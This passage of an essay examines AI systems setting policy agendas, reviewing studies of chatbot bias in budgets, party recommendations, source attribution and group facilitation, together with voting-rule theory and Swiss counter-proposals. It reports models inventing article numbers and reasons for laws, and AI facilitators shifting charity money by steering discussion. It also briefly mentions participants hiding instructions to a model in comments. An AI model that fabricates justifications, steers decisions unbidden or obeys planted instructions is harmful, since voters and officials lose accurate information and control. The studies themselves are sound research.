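Chatbots seem to favour small steps on environmental policy. Van der Ven led a study of how four chatbots answered questions about nine environmental issues. According to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*, the chatbots consistently proposed incremental measures and emphasised the responsibility of governments over that of businesses and investors. In *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Van der Ven warns that people who accept chatbots' answers uncritically may reinforce ineffective responses to ecological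 crises. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, according to Vote Earth Now's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions*, so current models may behave differently.

If the options on the five-voter spending line stop at 30, the median voter has to settle for 30 instead of 50, although small steps may be the most practical.

A model may also favour an option because information about it is easy to find. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five models which party to support in Japan's 2026 lower house election, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. Left-leaning policy views made all five much more likely to recommend the Communist Party, although other parties held the same positions on those issues. For example, opposing a constitutional amendment raised the chance of that recommendation by 37 to 98 percentage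 points, depending on the model. When the profiles included no policy views, the models showed no uniform left-wing bias.

Miyazaki and Hall attribute this to the sources available. AI systems can read the Communist Party's website and newspaper, but major Japanese news outlets block them. This explanation is plausible, but the citations cannot prove it, partly because Gemini almost never included links in its answers. In the council's case, a supermarket chain might have a detailed proposal online while the residents' plan for a park exists only on paper.

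### Dividing a social budget

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 divide a national social budget for Spain and another for Germany among 72 categories in 12 areas. Each model did the task six times per country, producing 48 budgets. On average, the models gave pensions about a third of the share that European governments do, and housing about four times the share that those governments do.

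The paper concludes that the models reflect public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment are more prominent than pensions. Another possible explanation is the form the models had to fill in, which had 72 categories, including only 5 for pensions and older people but 7 for housing. The last column of the table shows the result if a model gave every category the same amount.

| Area | Actual European spending | Average of the four models | Same amount for every category |
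| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pensions and older people | 40–45% | 14–15% | 6.9% |
| Health | 25–30% | 18.6% | 15.3% |
| Housing | 1–3% | 8–9% | 9.7% |
| Employment | 5–6% | 11.2% | 9.7% |
| Family | 8–10% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

In all five areas, the models' average is closer to the equal split than to actual spending. The comparison with real budgets is also somewhat unfair, because the actual shares listed in the paper leave little for education, justice or the environment, which the models also had to fund. Whoever wrote the categories may therefore have influenced the budgets as much as the models' training did. Repeating the test with pensions divided into more categories would help show whether this is true.

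All the models used the same form, so the form can't explain the differences between them. In Spain, Claude gave 25.6% of the budget to pensions and GPT-4o gave 7.9%, so an operator could change the pension share of a draft budget by almost 18 percentage points just by switching models. A company's home country was a poor guide to these differences, because the two most similar models were Claude, which is American, and DeepSeek, which is Chinese.

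All of these budgets would cut pensions drastically. If a government put them to a vote, voters who wanted to keep spending near its present level would have to reject the whole menu and hope that last year's budget would then apply.

### What models notice in a policy

A model that compares policies can leave out a goal as well as an option. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same checklist for scoring AI policies on five goals: national security, safety, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro both gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 100 out of 100 on competition, but on industrial policy Grok gave it 0 and Gemini gave it 2.5. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the AI provisions of a US defence bill about 45 on safety, while DeepSeek gave them 0 on competition and civil rights.

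*When Federal Agencies Pick AI Vendors, They Are Buying Different Policy Interpretations* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a shorter article on the same research, reports that Grok typically put more than 70% of its total score on one goal. ChatGPT and Claude were more than twice as likely as Grok to recognise several goals. One example was a Biden administration rule on which countries could get the most powerful American AI systems. All three models classified it as a national security measure, but only ChatGPT and Claude also identified its cybersecurity safeguards and audit requirements. A legislator who relied on Grok's scores might not realise that repealing the rule would also remove these protections.

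A concentrated score isn't necessarily wrong. The researchers' own benchmark is a program that measures how closely a document's wording matches each item on the checklist, and it spreads its scores widely. It gave the defence bill 60 for national security and 49 for competition, although few readers would say the bill was nearly as much about competition as about defence. The program also doesn't distinguish between laws that promote something and laws that restrict it. Carvão and colleagues used only one form of prompt, and their paper groups a sixth model, Kimi, with the broad scorers, while their article groups it with the models that assign zeros. Even so, the study is good evidence that changing the model can change which trade-offs appear in a comparison.

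Models can also misstate the reasons for a proposal. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six models the contents of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked them to write the likely official justification. An LLM compared the 450 answers with the real memoranda and scored them out of 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

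The models did best on laws that implement EU directives, whose justifications follow a familiar pattern. They did worse on more political proposals, such as reserving funds for a particular religious institution, and made up plausible reasons for them. Claude Haiku often found the right kind of argument but supported it with invented article numbers or wrong dates.

The difference in scores was modest, with averages of 4.53 for the easiest laws and 3.93 for the hardest. The LLM judge never gave a score below 3 and tended to rate longer answers higher. An official memorandum may also omit the real political motive. Still, the pattern suggests that a model summarising a councillor's plan for a park may give general reasons, such as health and wildlife, and miss the local one, for example that the nearby school has no playing field.

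### Who is asking and who made the proposal

Marsh found that changing a politician's name reversed a model's answer, but the test has an important weakness. The prompt asked the model to reply to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, a Christian Democrat. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The model told Esken's office that the evidence favoured strong regulation and Merz's office that it favoured caution, each time with "medium confidence".

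However, Esken's email said that her office supported strong regulation, and Merz's said that his was worried about the burden on companies. The model may have been agreeing with these views, and the names may have made no difference. Either cause would be a problem for a minister who asks for an evidence-based menu, because the answer might just repeat what the minister already believed. Marsh also found cases in which similar changes had no effect. The test shows that a model can present the same evidence as supporting opposite conclusions, but not how often this happens.

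In another test, only the stated source of an argument changed. A model rated an argument for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to a university economics institute, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model judged that the foundation was unlikely to say this and counted that against the argument.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes the limits of the audit that produced such results. The audit used 26 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. Most runs presented all the versions in a single conversation, so earlier ratings could influence later ones, and in eight runs the rating never changed. An unexpected source sometimes raised the rating, as when one model rated an argument for loosening Germany's limits on public debt higher when the source was a politician known for strict budgets.

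Loi then ran a larger study of newer systems, with separate requests and a plan registered in advance. It produced 2,976 ratings. GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument an average rating of 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. A civil rights argument received almost equal ratings with the same two sources, 0.74 and 0.72, so the model wasn't marking down everything from CODEPINK. GPT-4o showed little of this pattern, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol showed it in several comparisons, so the problem seems to persist in newer models.

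A stated source sometimes affects how a model judges almost any argument. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) found that four models agreed less with statements when the prompt attributed them to "a person from China". The largest drop was in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, whose agreement with statements about politics and international relations fell by about 24%.

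An operator can prevent much of this by removing names before a model scores proposals. Loi objects to always ignoring the source, because when nobody can check a claim directly, its source can be evidence of whether it is true. For example, an estimate of the railway site's value deserves some suspicion if it comes from the company that wants to buy the site. The operator could address this objection by having the model score the proposals without names, then listing any conflicts of interest separately.

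The wording of a choice can have an even larger effect on models. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on a group vote in which each voter's interest conflicted with the group's. The share of responses in favor of one option rose from 4.3% to 68.8% when the choice was described in a different but logically equivalent way. Operators who use models to predict how people will vote should therefore try several wordings before they drop an option for lack of support.

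### Groups with an AI facilitator

The best evidence on steering comes from groups deciding how to divide real money. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, put 879 participants into groups of three. In each of three rounds, the members individually divided a budget among three charities, discussed it online for five minutes and divided it again. The researchers used the final answers to distribute $7,200, giving more weight to groups that agreed more closely.

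In the first experiment, 204 people used facilitators based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. In the second, 675 people had one round without a facilitator, one in which Gemini mainly summarised the discussion, and one in which Gemini asked questions to prevent common problems. Neither Gemini facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because the typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after the first discussion.

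The facilitators changed where some of the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. An equal split would give each charity a third of the budget, so 5.5 points is about a sixth of an equal share. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, which involved eighteen comparisons (nine charities and two facilitators), so the shift could have been a chance finding. But they report a p-value below 0.001, which remains significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons.

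Transcripts suggest this happened because the facilitators often repeated one member's proposed division of the money, which could make an unusual suggestion look like the starting point for everyone else. Nobody had told the software to favour or oppose a charity. A council's facilitator could have the same effect by repeating the first figure anyone mentions for the rent.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the facilitators did not even out how many messages each member wrote. In the first experiment, Gemini wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether a facilitator is neutral. The study did not test human facilitators, who might also have changed where the money went, and its five-minute discussions may not resemble a long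 council debate.

### When models choose or negotiate for people

A group, such as a council, that asks a model for "the option that suits everyone best" without saying how to combine its members' preferences leaves the choice of voting rule to the model. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave three models 600 cases in which two reasonable rules led to different choices. In one experiment, the model from the GPT family followed the additive rule, which adds up everyone's ratings, in 79% of cases, compared with 81% for Qwen and 53% for Claude. In a second experiment, the figures were 58% for the GPT model, 86% for Qwen and 41% for Claude.

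Other systems give each person an AI agent to negotiate for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) had such agents agree on a group budget, then measured how close the result was to what each person wanted. If someone wanted to divide the money 50–30–20 and the group chose 40–40–20, the score would be 90 out of 100, because 10% of the money wasn't spent where that person wanted.

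Agents had more influence if they were instructed to write long messages, cooperate less or state preferences as numbers, or if they spoke later. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large had the least. People with equal rights in such a system could therefore have unequal influence because of the software representing them. An operator could reduce this inequality by using one model for everyone, limiting message length and randomising the speaking order.

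The choice of voting rule can limit the damage from inaccurate AI votes. Majumdar and colleagues compared ways of counting votes on local projects in Aarau. The usual method funds the most popular projects first until the money runs out. The *method of equal shares* gives each voter an equal share of the budget, which can go only to projects that voter supports.

Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 100. Sixty of them support three road projects costing 30 each, and the other forty support two library projects costing 20 each. The usual method funds all three road projects, which leaves too little for a library project. Under equal shares, the road supporters have 60 to spend, enough for two of their projects, and the library supporters have 40, enough for both of theirs.

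When LLMs voted in place of the residents, equal shares and a similar proportional method produced results that matched the human results 69.9% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the usual method. Part of the advantage came from equal shares funding more projects, but the match rate was still 22.8% higher when the researchers compared the same number of winners. The researchers suggest that cheap projects need only a few supporters to win, so many of them still win despite errors in individual votes.

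This is encouraging evidence for using proportional rules when a city has many projects to fund. It is less relevant to the railway site, where the council can choose only one use for the land. Equal shares also cannot fund a project that is not on the ballot.

### How close the tests come to a real vote

An AI-made menu can change a result by omission only if the model leaves out an option that would have won and nobody adds it back before the vote. The tests of lists and budgets measure what models produce, but not whether people would have preferred something else or added it themselves. The charity experiments measured people's decisions, but every group had a fixed set of charities, so the facilitator could not remove one.

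*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) comes closer to Romer and Rosenthal's model. A language model made a single final offer, and three representatives cast binding votes on it under majority rule or unanimity. If the offer failed, a fallback took effect. In some games, the proposer could see how many of the three constituencies would gain from each plan. However, the representatives were copies of the same model, each told to maximise its own constituency's payoff. Human voters may care about fairness, misunderstand the offer or reject it out of anger.

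Low and colleagues tested a different part of the process by comparing ten ways to produce a group statement on the Habermolt site. In the simplest, one model read all the opinions and wrote the statement. In another, a model wrote 15 deliberately varied candidates, and here too the users' agents, rather than the users themselves, ranked them. The choice of method affected how well a statement represented people's views and how far anyone could act on it.

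No published experiment appears to have compared AI-made and human-made menus in a binding vote by a legislature or electorate. To run one, researchers could give some committees a list from an AI system and others a list from experienced staff, and give all the committees the same right to add options. After the vote, all members would rank every option from both lists. If an option missing from the AI's list beat that list's winner head to head, the researchers would know that the omission had mattered.

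A smaller test could use the Habermas Machine, whose participants voted on AI-written statements. After each group chose a winner, the researchers could show its members a random sample of the discarded statements and ask whether they preferred any of them to the winner.

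## Whether approving a controlled list counts as consent

If voters prefer a discarded option to the one they approved, it is fair to ask whether they really consented to the result. In the spending example, the five voters freely approve 70 over a fallback of 30, by three votes to two. The setter never offers 50, which would have beaten either figure by the same margin.

Consent can authorize officials to spend 70, and it can also be evidence that voters wanted to spend 70. Someone who buys a ticket from the only ferry company on an island has agreed to pay the fare, but the purchase doesn't show that passengers would have chosen that fare.

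### Approval as enough

On the simplest view, the voters consented because they could have refused. Nobody deceived them, and a "no" would have kept spending at 30. The political scientists Austin Ranney and Willmoore Kendall wrote in 1956 that a decision's claim to be democratic "depends upon how it was made, not upon its content". One reason to judge decisions this way is that people disagree about which results are good, so judging them by results would restart the argument the vote was meant to end.

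But the right to refuse is worth less when the fallback is worse. With a fallback of 10, even a proposal to spend 90 passes, although all five voters would rather spend 80. If approval were enough for consent, they would have consented to 90 just as fully as to 70.

Flanagan's *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy* describes a problem for anyone who judges decisions only by whether the process treats people equally. If equal treatment means equal influence over the policy itself, the approval of 70 fails, because a majority preferred 50. But so does any law that elected representatives pass against public opinion after careful thought, and most people accept that representatives may sometimes do this. In a majority cycle, every possible result would fail.

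Alternatively, people may need equal influence only over the choice of procedure. In that case 70 is fine if the voters agreed to let one official make the only proposal. But they could also agree to elect a monarch, and few people would call the monarch's decrees democratic. Flanagan sees this dilemma as a reason to prefer theories in which it also matters whether a procedure tends to produce good decisions.

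Focusing on procedure helps a council ask whether anyone agreed to the procedure. If officials gradually start using a chatbot to shortlist proposals, the council may never have decided to give it that job.

### Final control over the agenda

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) imagines an association whose members want to govern themselves as equals. They can all speak, learn about the issues and cast an equal vote. A few of them then suggest that meetings vote only on matters chosen by an executive committee made up of the largest property owners. Every vote would still be fair, but the committee would never let through a proposal that threatened its members' interests. Dahl therefore also requires that the association's members have final control over the agenda.

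To meet this requirement, members must be able to decide how matters reach the agenda and, if they choose, which matters do. They could give the job of writing lists to a clerk, a committee or an AI system, provided they can take it back. The voters in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, who grant a closed rule to a well-informed drafter, keep final control if they can choose differently next time. Similarly, the approval of 70 meets Dahl's requirement if the voters gave the setter the sole right to propose and can withdraw it.

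Real governments often fall short of this. Dahl himself says no state has ever fully met his criteria. Carpenter (2023), in *Agenda Democracy*, expects a few people to control the agenda tightly even in democracies. He points out that Harrington and Rousseau both designed ideal republics in which the people voted on laws but others proposed them. Carpenter therefore emphasises ways to force an issue onto the agenda from outside. Opponents of slavery, for example, petitioned legislatures to take up the issue when many people assumed that legislatures could not or should not.

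The philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that popular control has two dimensions. Elections help bring forward policies that serve people's shared interests, and the power to contest decisions, for instance in a court or tribunal, helps remove policies that don't.

The power to contest may not be enough for the five voters. If they get the approval of 70 overturned, spending returns to 30, which is just as far from the 50 that the median voter wants. To get 50, they also need the right to add a proposal.

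In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that taking some decisions away from politicians is compatible with democracy as he understands it. Many people already accept this for drawing electoral districts, where politicians have an obvious interest in the result. The same reasoning could justify using an AI system as an agenda setter, if people had an effective way to challenge its lists.

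### Voting as a way to remove rulers

Riker expected less from voting and valued elections mainly because they let people remove officials. According to *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, Dahl's early work was similarly modest, aiming less to let the people decide outcomes than to ensure that nobody had unchecked power.

On this view, the vote for 70 doesn't have to express what the people want, as long as they can remove whoever wrote the menu. Even this standard can be hard to meet. Voters who see only that 70 passed may conclude that the superintendent is doing a good job. And if voters remove councillors who rely on an AI system, the next council may keep the same system under the same contract.

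Riker's modest view also rests on the claim that majorities often have no coherent preference. It is therefore more persuasive when there is a majority cycle than in the case of the five voters, who would settle on 50.

### The case for AI-made menus

People who set agendas raise the same problems. Somebody always decides what comes to a vote, and that person usually has interests of their own, as did some of Oregon's school officials and the departments Kissinger complained about. A council that refuses an AI-written list will get one from an official, a party leader or a consultant instead, so it should compare the AI's list with the one that person would write.

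An AI system may also be able to take more people's ideas into account. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that human mediators can compete with the Habermas Machine in groups of five, but argues that no human could combine a thousand opinions. Civil servants, however, summarise large consultations, though slowly. Participants also saw the machine's statements as more impartial than those of human mediators.

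The paper suggests handling 1,000 residents in stages. The system would look for common ground within each of 100 groups of ten, then among the groups in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could read the statements from every stage, which would help them check the result.

This could bring in ideas that an official would never have read, but it could also lose others. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 residents want a park on the railway site, with one of them in each group. If each group's statement omits ideas that only one member supports, the park disappears at the first stage. Counting the suggestions would have revealed 100 supporters.

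### Doubts about using AI in formal decisions

Lazar and Manuali (2025), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, cite evidence that LLM summaries capture common points but often miss rare ones. A rare point might be the best idea in a consultation, or a warning from the few people a policy would seriously harm. Lazar and Manuali accept that human summarisers are biased too. But humans can be held to account for their mistakes, and different people's biases are likely to cancel out, while one model's bias can affect a huge number of summaries. Most of the tests they cite date from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may miss less, but they still cannot be held to account for what they miss.

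Lazar and Manuali also doubt that approval shows an AI-written option to be a real advance. In Fish and colleagues' study, 84% of participants said that the statement the system assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". They argue that a statement may win support by being vague, and that people might have preferred a different set of statements. Only the second objection applies to the five voters' approval of 70, because 70 is a precise figure.

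Their most serious objection concerns the people who lose. After an ordinary majority vote, the losers can see how the result came about, which gives them some reason to accept it. If an LLM made the decision, they could not inspect its reasoning or be sure that nobody had tampered with it, and running it again might give a different answer. This is a strong argument against letting an LLM make the final choice. It is weaker when people can add missing options to the AI's list, vote on it and see the count. If the list is closed, though, voters still cannot see how the options were selected.

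Lazar and Manuali think that an open enough debate will usually produce a wide enough range of proposals without AI. The spending example partly supports them, since anyone could have thought of 50 and the voters lacked only the right to vote on it. The park is a harder case for their view, because councillors might not think of it. Lazar and Manuali would rather use LLMs outside formal decisions, to help citizens find and understand information. They would presumably prefer a chatbot that told voters about the missing 50 to one that wrote the ballot.

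Some political scientists object that deliberation tools collect opinions from individuals, while democracy depends on lasting groups such as parties, unions, churches and campaigns. Members of these groups work out together what they want and bargain with rivals. They can accept a defeat because they expect another chance.

The two sides draw different lessons from a reform of how the United States allocates donated kidneys, which followed long public consultations. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* praises the result and says the only serious limitation was that it took 20 years. It suggests AI could make such consultations faster. But the long argument brought doctors, patients and donor families together repeatedly, which may have helped them accept a compromise that fully satisfied none of them.

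Lasting groups matter to the five voters because a taxpayers' association that wanted 50 can return next year and demand it, while a thousand people who each typed an opinion into a website probably won't. But these groups have agenda setters too, since their leaders choose what to demand, and people who belong to no group may find a website easier to use. The groups' ability to return with a demand is a good reason not to replace them with AI tools, but they could use the tools too.

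### Steering that nobody intended

Dahl's requirement is about who controls the agenda, whatever their motives. If the setter left out 50 by accident, the approval of 70 is no better evidence of what voters wanted than if the setter had left it out on purpose.

Intention does matter for blame and for what voters should expect next. A setter who forgot 50 will probably add it when someone asks, while one who excluded it on purpose may look for another way to keep it out. But motives can be hard to establish. Carpenter discusses Senator Chauncey Depew, who tied the direct election of US senators to a voting-rights measure that Southern senators could not accept. Depew may have sincerely wanted both, or he may have been trying to block direct election, as Riker thought.

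An AI system can steer a decision while working exactly as its developer intended. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues point out in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* that a government that buys a model also gets its developer's values as default settings. These defaults have the most influence when the government lacks the skill or authority to change them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also explain why it is hard to find out what happened when something goes wrong. A committee can question an official under oath about a missing option, but a model's explanation may not match the process that produced the list, and trade secrecy may stop the committee from investigating further.

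The body that puts the list to a vote should be held responsible first, because it can check the list or refuse to use it. The operator should answer for its instructions and filters, and the developer for tendencies it knew about but didn't disclose. They can owe voters an explanation and a correction even if they did nothing wrong, just as an election official who finds a mislaid box of ballots has to count them even if someone else mislaid it. But people are at fault if they know about an omission and let it continue, for example if councillors keep using a tool unchanged after learning that it tends to leave out parks.

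### Would another setter have got a different result?

To judge how much an approval is worth, it helps to ask whether different setters would have obtained different results from the same voters, and whether those voters could have found out and reopened the list.

The first question has an exact answer for the five voters. In this table's two middle columns, the setter makes one proposal under a closed rule, while in the last column anyone can propose an alternative.

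| What the setter wants | Result with a fallback of 30 | Result with a fallback of 45 | Result if anyone can propose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 90 | 70 | 55 | 50 |

With a fallback of 30, the result can be anything from 30 to 70, depending on the setter, so approval of 70 is weak evidence of what the voters wanted. With a fallback of 45, the range narrows to 45 to 55. If anyone can propose an alternative, the result is 50 whoever the setter is, so it no longer matters much whether a person or a machine wrote the first draft.

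A council can estimate the setter's influence by getting more than one list. For the railway site, it could ask an AI system, an experienced planner and a residents' group for three options each, then have the councillors privately rank all the options. The rankings would show which option would have won from each list. Using three AI models instead would be a weaker test, since they may leave out the same options. Different winners wouldn't prove that any setter acted badly. In a majority cycle, some disagreement is normal, and it matters more whether voters can reopen the list.

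To find out what is missing from the menu, voters need to see the setter's instructions and the rejected options. They also need independent sources of information. Dahl argues that in a large democracy such sources must actually exist, and citizens must have a legal right to seek them out. A second chatbot from the same operator would not be independent.

Voters as well as the setter must have the right to reopen the list. If the setter can ask again after a defeat but voters cannot ask again after an approval, the setter has several chances and needs to win only once. Annual votes don't solve this. If the last approved budget becomes the fallback, as in Oregon after 1987, a setter who wants 90 can propose nothing, and spending stays at the 70 approved earlier even though a majority still prefers 50.

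The chance to reopen a decision must also come early enough to change it. Voters who can make their own proposals can correct a school budget a year later. But if the council signs a 99-year lease with the supermarket and then learns that most councillors wanted a park, it will probably be too late.

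## Rules that limit whoever sets the options

### Amendments from the floor

The most direct way to limit a setter is to let voters change the list. If the setter proposes spending 70 and the fallback is 30, an open rule lets any of the five voters propose 50 instead. 50 will then pass because it is the Condorcet winner. Voters can also restore an option that someone left out by accident.

The right to amend limits the setter less if the setter can withdraw a proposal once voters have changed it. The setter may prefer the status quo to the amended version, as did the committee chair who left spending at 85. Voters therefore also need a way to force a vote, such as a discharge petition. However, allowing amendments can reduce what voters learn from a drafter who knows much more than they do. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, a drafter whose aims are close to the voters' reveals more under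 a closed rule, which bars amendments.

When a decision involves several issues, amendments can restart a majority cycle. Under an open rule, the council that approved 35 flats could return to its original plan for 50, because two of the three councillors preferred it. The opponent of the flats could then propose the extra parking again. The council would cycle through the same three plans until somebody ended the debate, and that person would determine which plan passed by choosing when to stop.

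A council can reduce this power by collecting all the amendments first and having members rank every version at once, with a rule, set in advance, for handling cycles. Cycles were uncommon in the PrefLib rankings, so for most decisions a missing option is probably a bigger danger than an endless series of amendments.

### Citizens' initiatives and Swiss counter-proposals

Initiatives limit gatekeeping by letting people outside the legislature put a proposal to a vote. Switzerland's 1999 constitution lets 100,000 voters request a constitutional amendment if they sign within 18 months, an average of about 180 signatures a day. An LLM can help a small group write the text, but the group still has to collect the signatures.

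The organisers then become setters, because voters cannot amend their text. Suppose current spending is 70, and a group that wants 20 proposes 31. The voters who want 20, 35 and 50 all prefer 31 to 70, so it passes. The median voter wants 50, so spending goes from 20 above that level to 19 below it.

The Swiss parliament can respond by putting a counter-proposal on the same ballot. Under the *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights*, voters answer three questions: whether they prefer the initiative to current law, whether they prefer the counter-proposal to current law, and which of the two should take effect if both pass. If parliament proposes 50, both proposals beat 70 by three votes to two, and 50 beats 31 by three to two on the third question.

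Together, the questions cover every head-to-head contest among the three options. If voters answer sincerely and a simple majority decides, any Condorcet winner will therefore win. Constitutional amendments also need a majority of the cantons (the Swiss states), and this requirement can change the result. A voter who likes the initiative best could still vote no to an acceptable counter-proposal, hoping that only the initiative passes.

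Before a reform in 1987, Swiss voters could not vote yes on both an initiative and its counter-proposal. In the spending example, the voters at 20 and 35 would have supported the initiative, the voter at 50 the counter-proposal, and the other two neither. Both proposals would have failed and spending would have stayed at 70, although a majority preferred either proposal to that. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, records critics' complaint that the ban on a double yes favoured the status quo. The Liechtenstein government's *The "double yes"* explains that parliament there could use counter-proposals deliberately to stop initiatives, because they regularly split the yes vote so that neither text got a majority.

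A vote on 8 March 2026 illustrates the current system. The Swiss Freedom Movement feared that cash would disappear and the state could then monitor people's payments. It collected more than 136,000 valid signatures for an initiative to guarantee a sufficient supply of coins or banknotes and require a referendum before Switzerland could replace the franc. The government thought the wording was too imprecise. Parliament's counter-proposal moved two existing legal provisions into the constitution, one making the franc the Swiss currency and the other making the National Bank responsible for supplying cash.

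Buchwalder (2026), in *L'argent liquide aura sa place*, gives the results:

| Question | Share of voters | Cantons, out of 23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes to the initiative | 45.6% | 9 |
| Yes to the counter-proposal | 73.4% | 23 |
| Prefer the counter-proposal if both pass | 62.6% | 21 |

The initiative failed, so the tie-break wasn't needed, though the counter-proposal would have won it. Under the old rule, the counter-proposal might not have passed. In the tie-break, 37.4% preferred the initiative, and some of them had also voted yes to the counter-proposal. If the old rule had made those people choose, and they had chosen the initiative, the counter-proposal would have received between 36% and 63%, depending on how many such people there were.

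For constitutional amendments, the people and the cantons can disagree in the tie-break between an initiative and a counter-proposal. Earlier attempts to allow a double yes stalled partly because there was no accepted way to resolve this. The Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* explains the present solution, which is to add each proposal's percentage of voters to its percentage of cantons. If 52% of voters but 40% of cantons prefer the initiative, it scores 92. The counter-proposal scores 48 + 60 = 108 and takes effect.

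Parliament keeps considerable power under this system, since it decides whether to offer an alternative and writes the text. gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse März 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,271 voters, found that hardly any disputed the aim of protecting cash and that they mainly disagreed about how to do it. Neither text gave people a right to pay in cash, so voters who wanted one could not vote for it. Still, Swissinfo reports that the movement's leader, Richard Koller, called the result a success. A small group without major political backing had forced a vote on the subject, even though parliament wrote the version that won.

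### A list that has to represent people

Amendments and initiatives correct a list after somebody has written it. Fish and colleagues propose a standard for the list itself. Their method, generative social choice, uses two kinds of LLM query. A *discriminative query* asks how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement. A *generative query* asks for a new statement that a given number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible.

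Suppose 100 people have described their views and the list has room for five statements. The process looks for a statement that 20 of them would like as much as possible, puts it on the list and sets those 20 people aside. It then does the same with the remaining 80, and continues until it has five statements, each assigned to 20 people.

Fish and colleagues prove that this process gives *balanced justified representation*. If at least 20 people would all rate the same statement 5 or more, at least one of them must be assigned a statement they rate 5 or more. This protects large groups with a shared view. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, including those nobody has thought of, so it is unusually relevant to missing options.

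The rule does not protect smaller groups. In a consultation of 1,000, the 100 residents who want a park fall short of the 200 needed for a list of five, but they would be just enough for a list of ten.

A representative list can also leave out the Condorcet winner. For the five voters on the spending line, a list of 35 and 72.5 meets the standard, with the three lower voters assigned to 35 and the two higher ones to 72.5. In a vote between these two options, 35 wins, although 50 would have beaten it. The method was designed to show the range of opinion, so a council that has to choose one policy should also look for compromises between the groups.

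The proof assumes that the LLM answers every query perfectly. If the model can read the views of at most an eighth of the people at once, then in the worst case any process that guarantees representation needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of people. Fish and colleagues prove this with artificial examples. They also show that random samples are enough if people's preferences have some structure, such as lying along a few dimensions. The sample size then doesn't depend on the population size.

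In their trial, 100 US residents answered questions about abortion policy, and GPT-4o turned the answers into five statements. A new sample of 100 people rated these statements, along with five that GPT-4o had written in response to a single prompt. The researchers then assigned 20 people to each statement to make the ratings as high as possible. With the single prompt, 78 people felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented, compared with 84 for the full process. The full process is much more complicated, and its small advantage may be partly due to chance.

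The researchers also looked for neglected groups by checking each list against the statements on the other. The largest group with a shared complaint had five members for the full process and nine for the single prompt, both well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee. But a check against five other statements cannot rule out a better one that neither method produced.

A 2025 follow-up by Niclas Boehmer, Fish and colleagues allows for errors of limited size instead of assuming perfect answers. If predicted ratings can be wrong by one level, the guarantee weakens by two. A group whose members would all give some statement a 6 is then guaranteed only that one member will get a statement they rate at least 4. If the model finds statements with half as many supporters as the best possible one, a group has to be twice as large to be protected. The researchers prove that no other method could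 do much better.

These limits matter in practice. In the abortion trial, the model's predictions were off by an average of 0.93 levels on a seven-level scale, and the guarantee depends on the largest error rather than the average. The model made these errors even though participants had given it a lot of information, typically spending 26 minutes on their answers.

The follow-up also limits the length of the whole list, so that a few long statements cannot crowd out the rest. With 80 people and a 160-word limit, a group of 20 is entitled to 40 words. The researchers tested the method on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 participants in a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. It outperformed four simpler methods in every test. In Bowling Green, its average rating was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.54 to 3.06 for the others.

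However, those ratings came from GPT-4o rather than from the people themselves. To make the test fairer, the researchers used a different prompt from the one the method uses to predict ratings. The predictions from the two prompts correlated only weakly, so at least one set must be a poor guide to what people think.

Organisers can check the AI's list without trusting the model. Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the list, and that organisers adopt the list only if none of those statements reveals a large group that the list does not represent. This would also guard against a participant who hides instructions to the model in a comment. The check can detect a missing option, such as a park, only if a participant has written a statement about it.

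### Splitting the work between bodies and models

A council could have one body draft the options, another choose the shortlist and a third write the ballot text. The UK already does something like this for referendums, where the Electoral Commission tests the government's wording.

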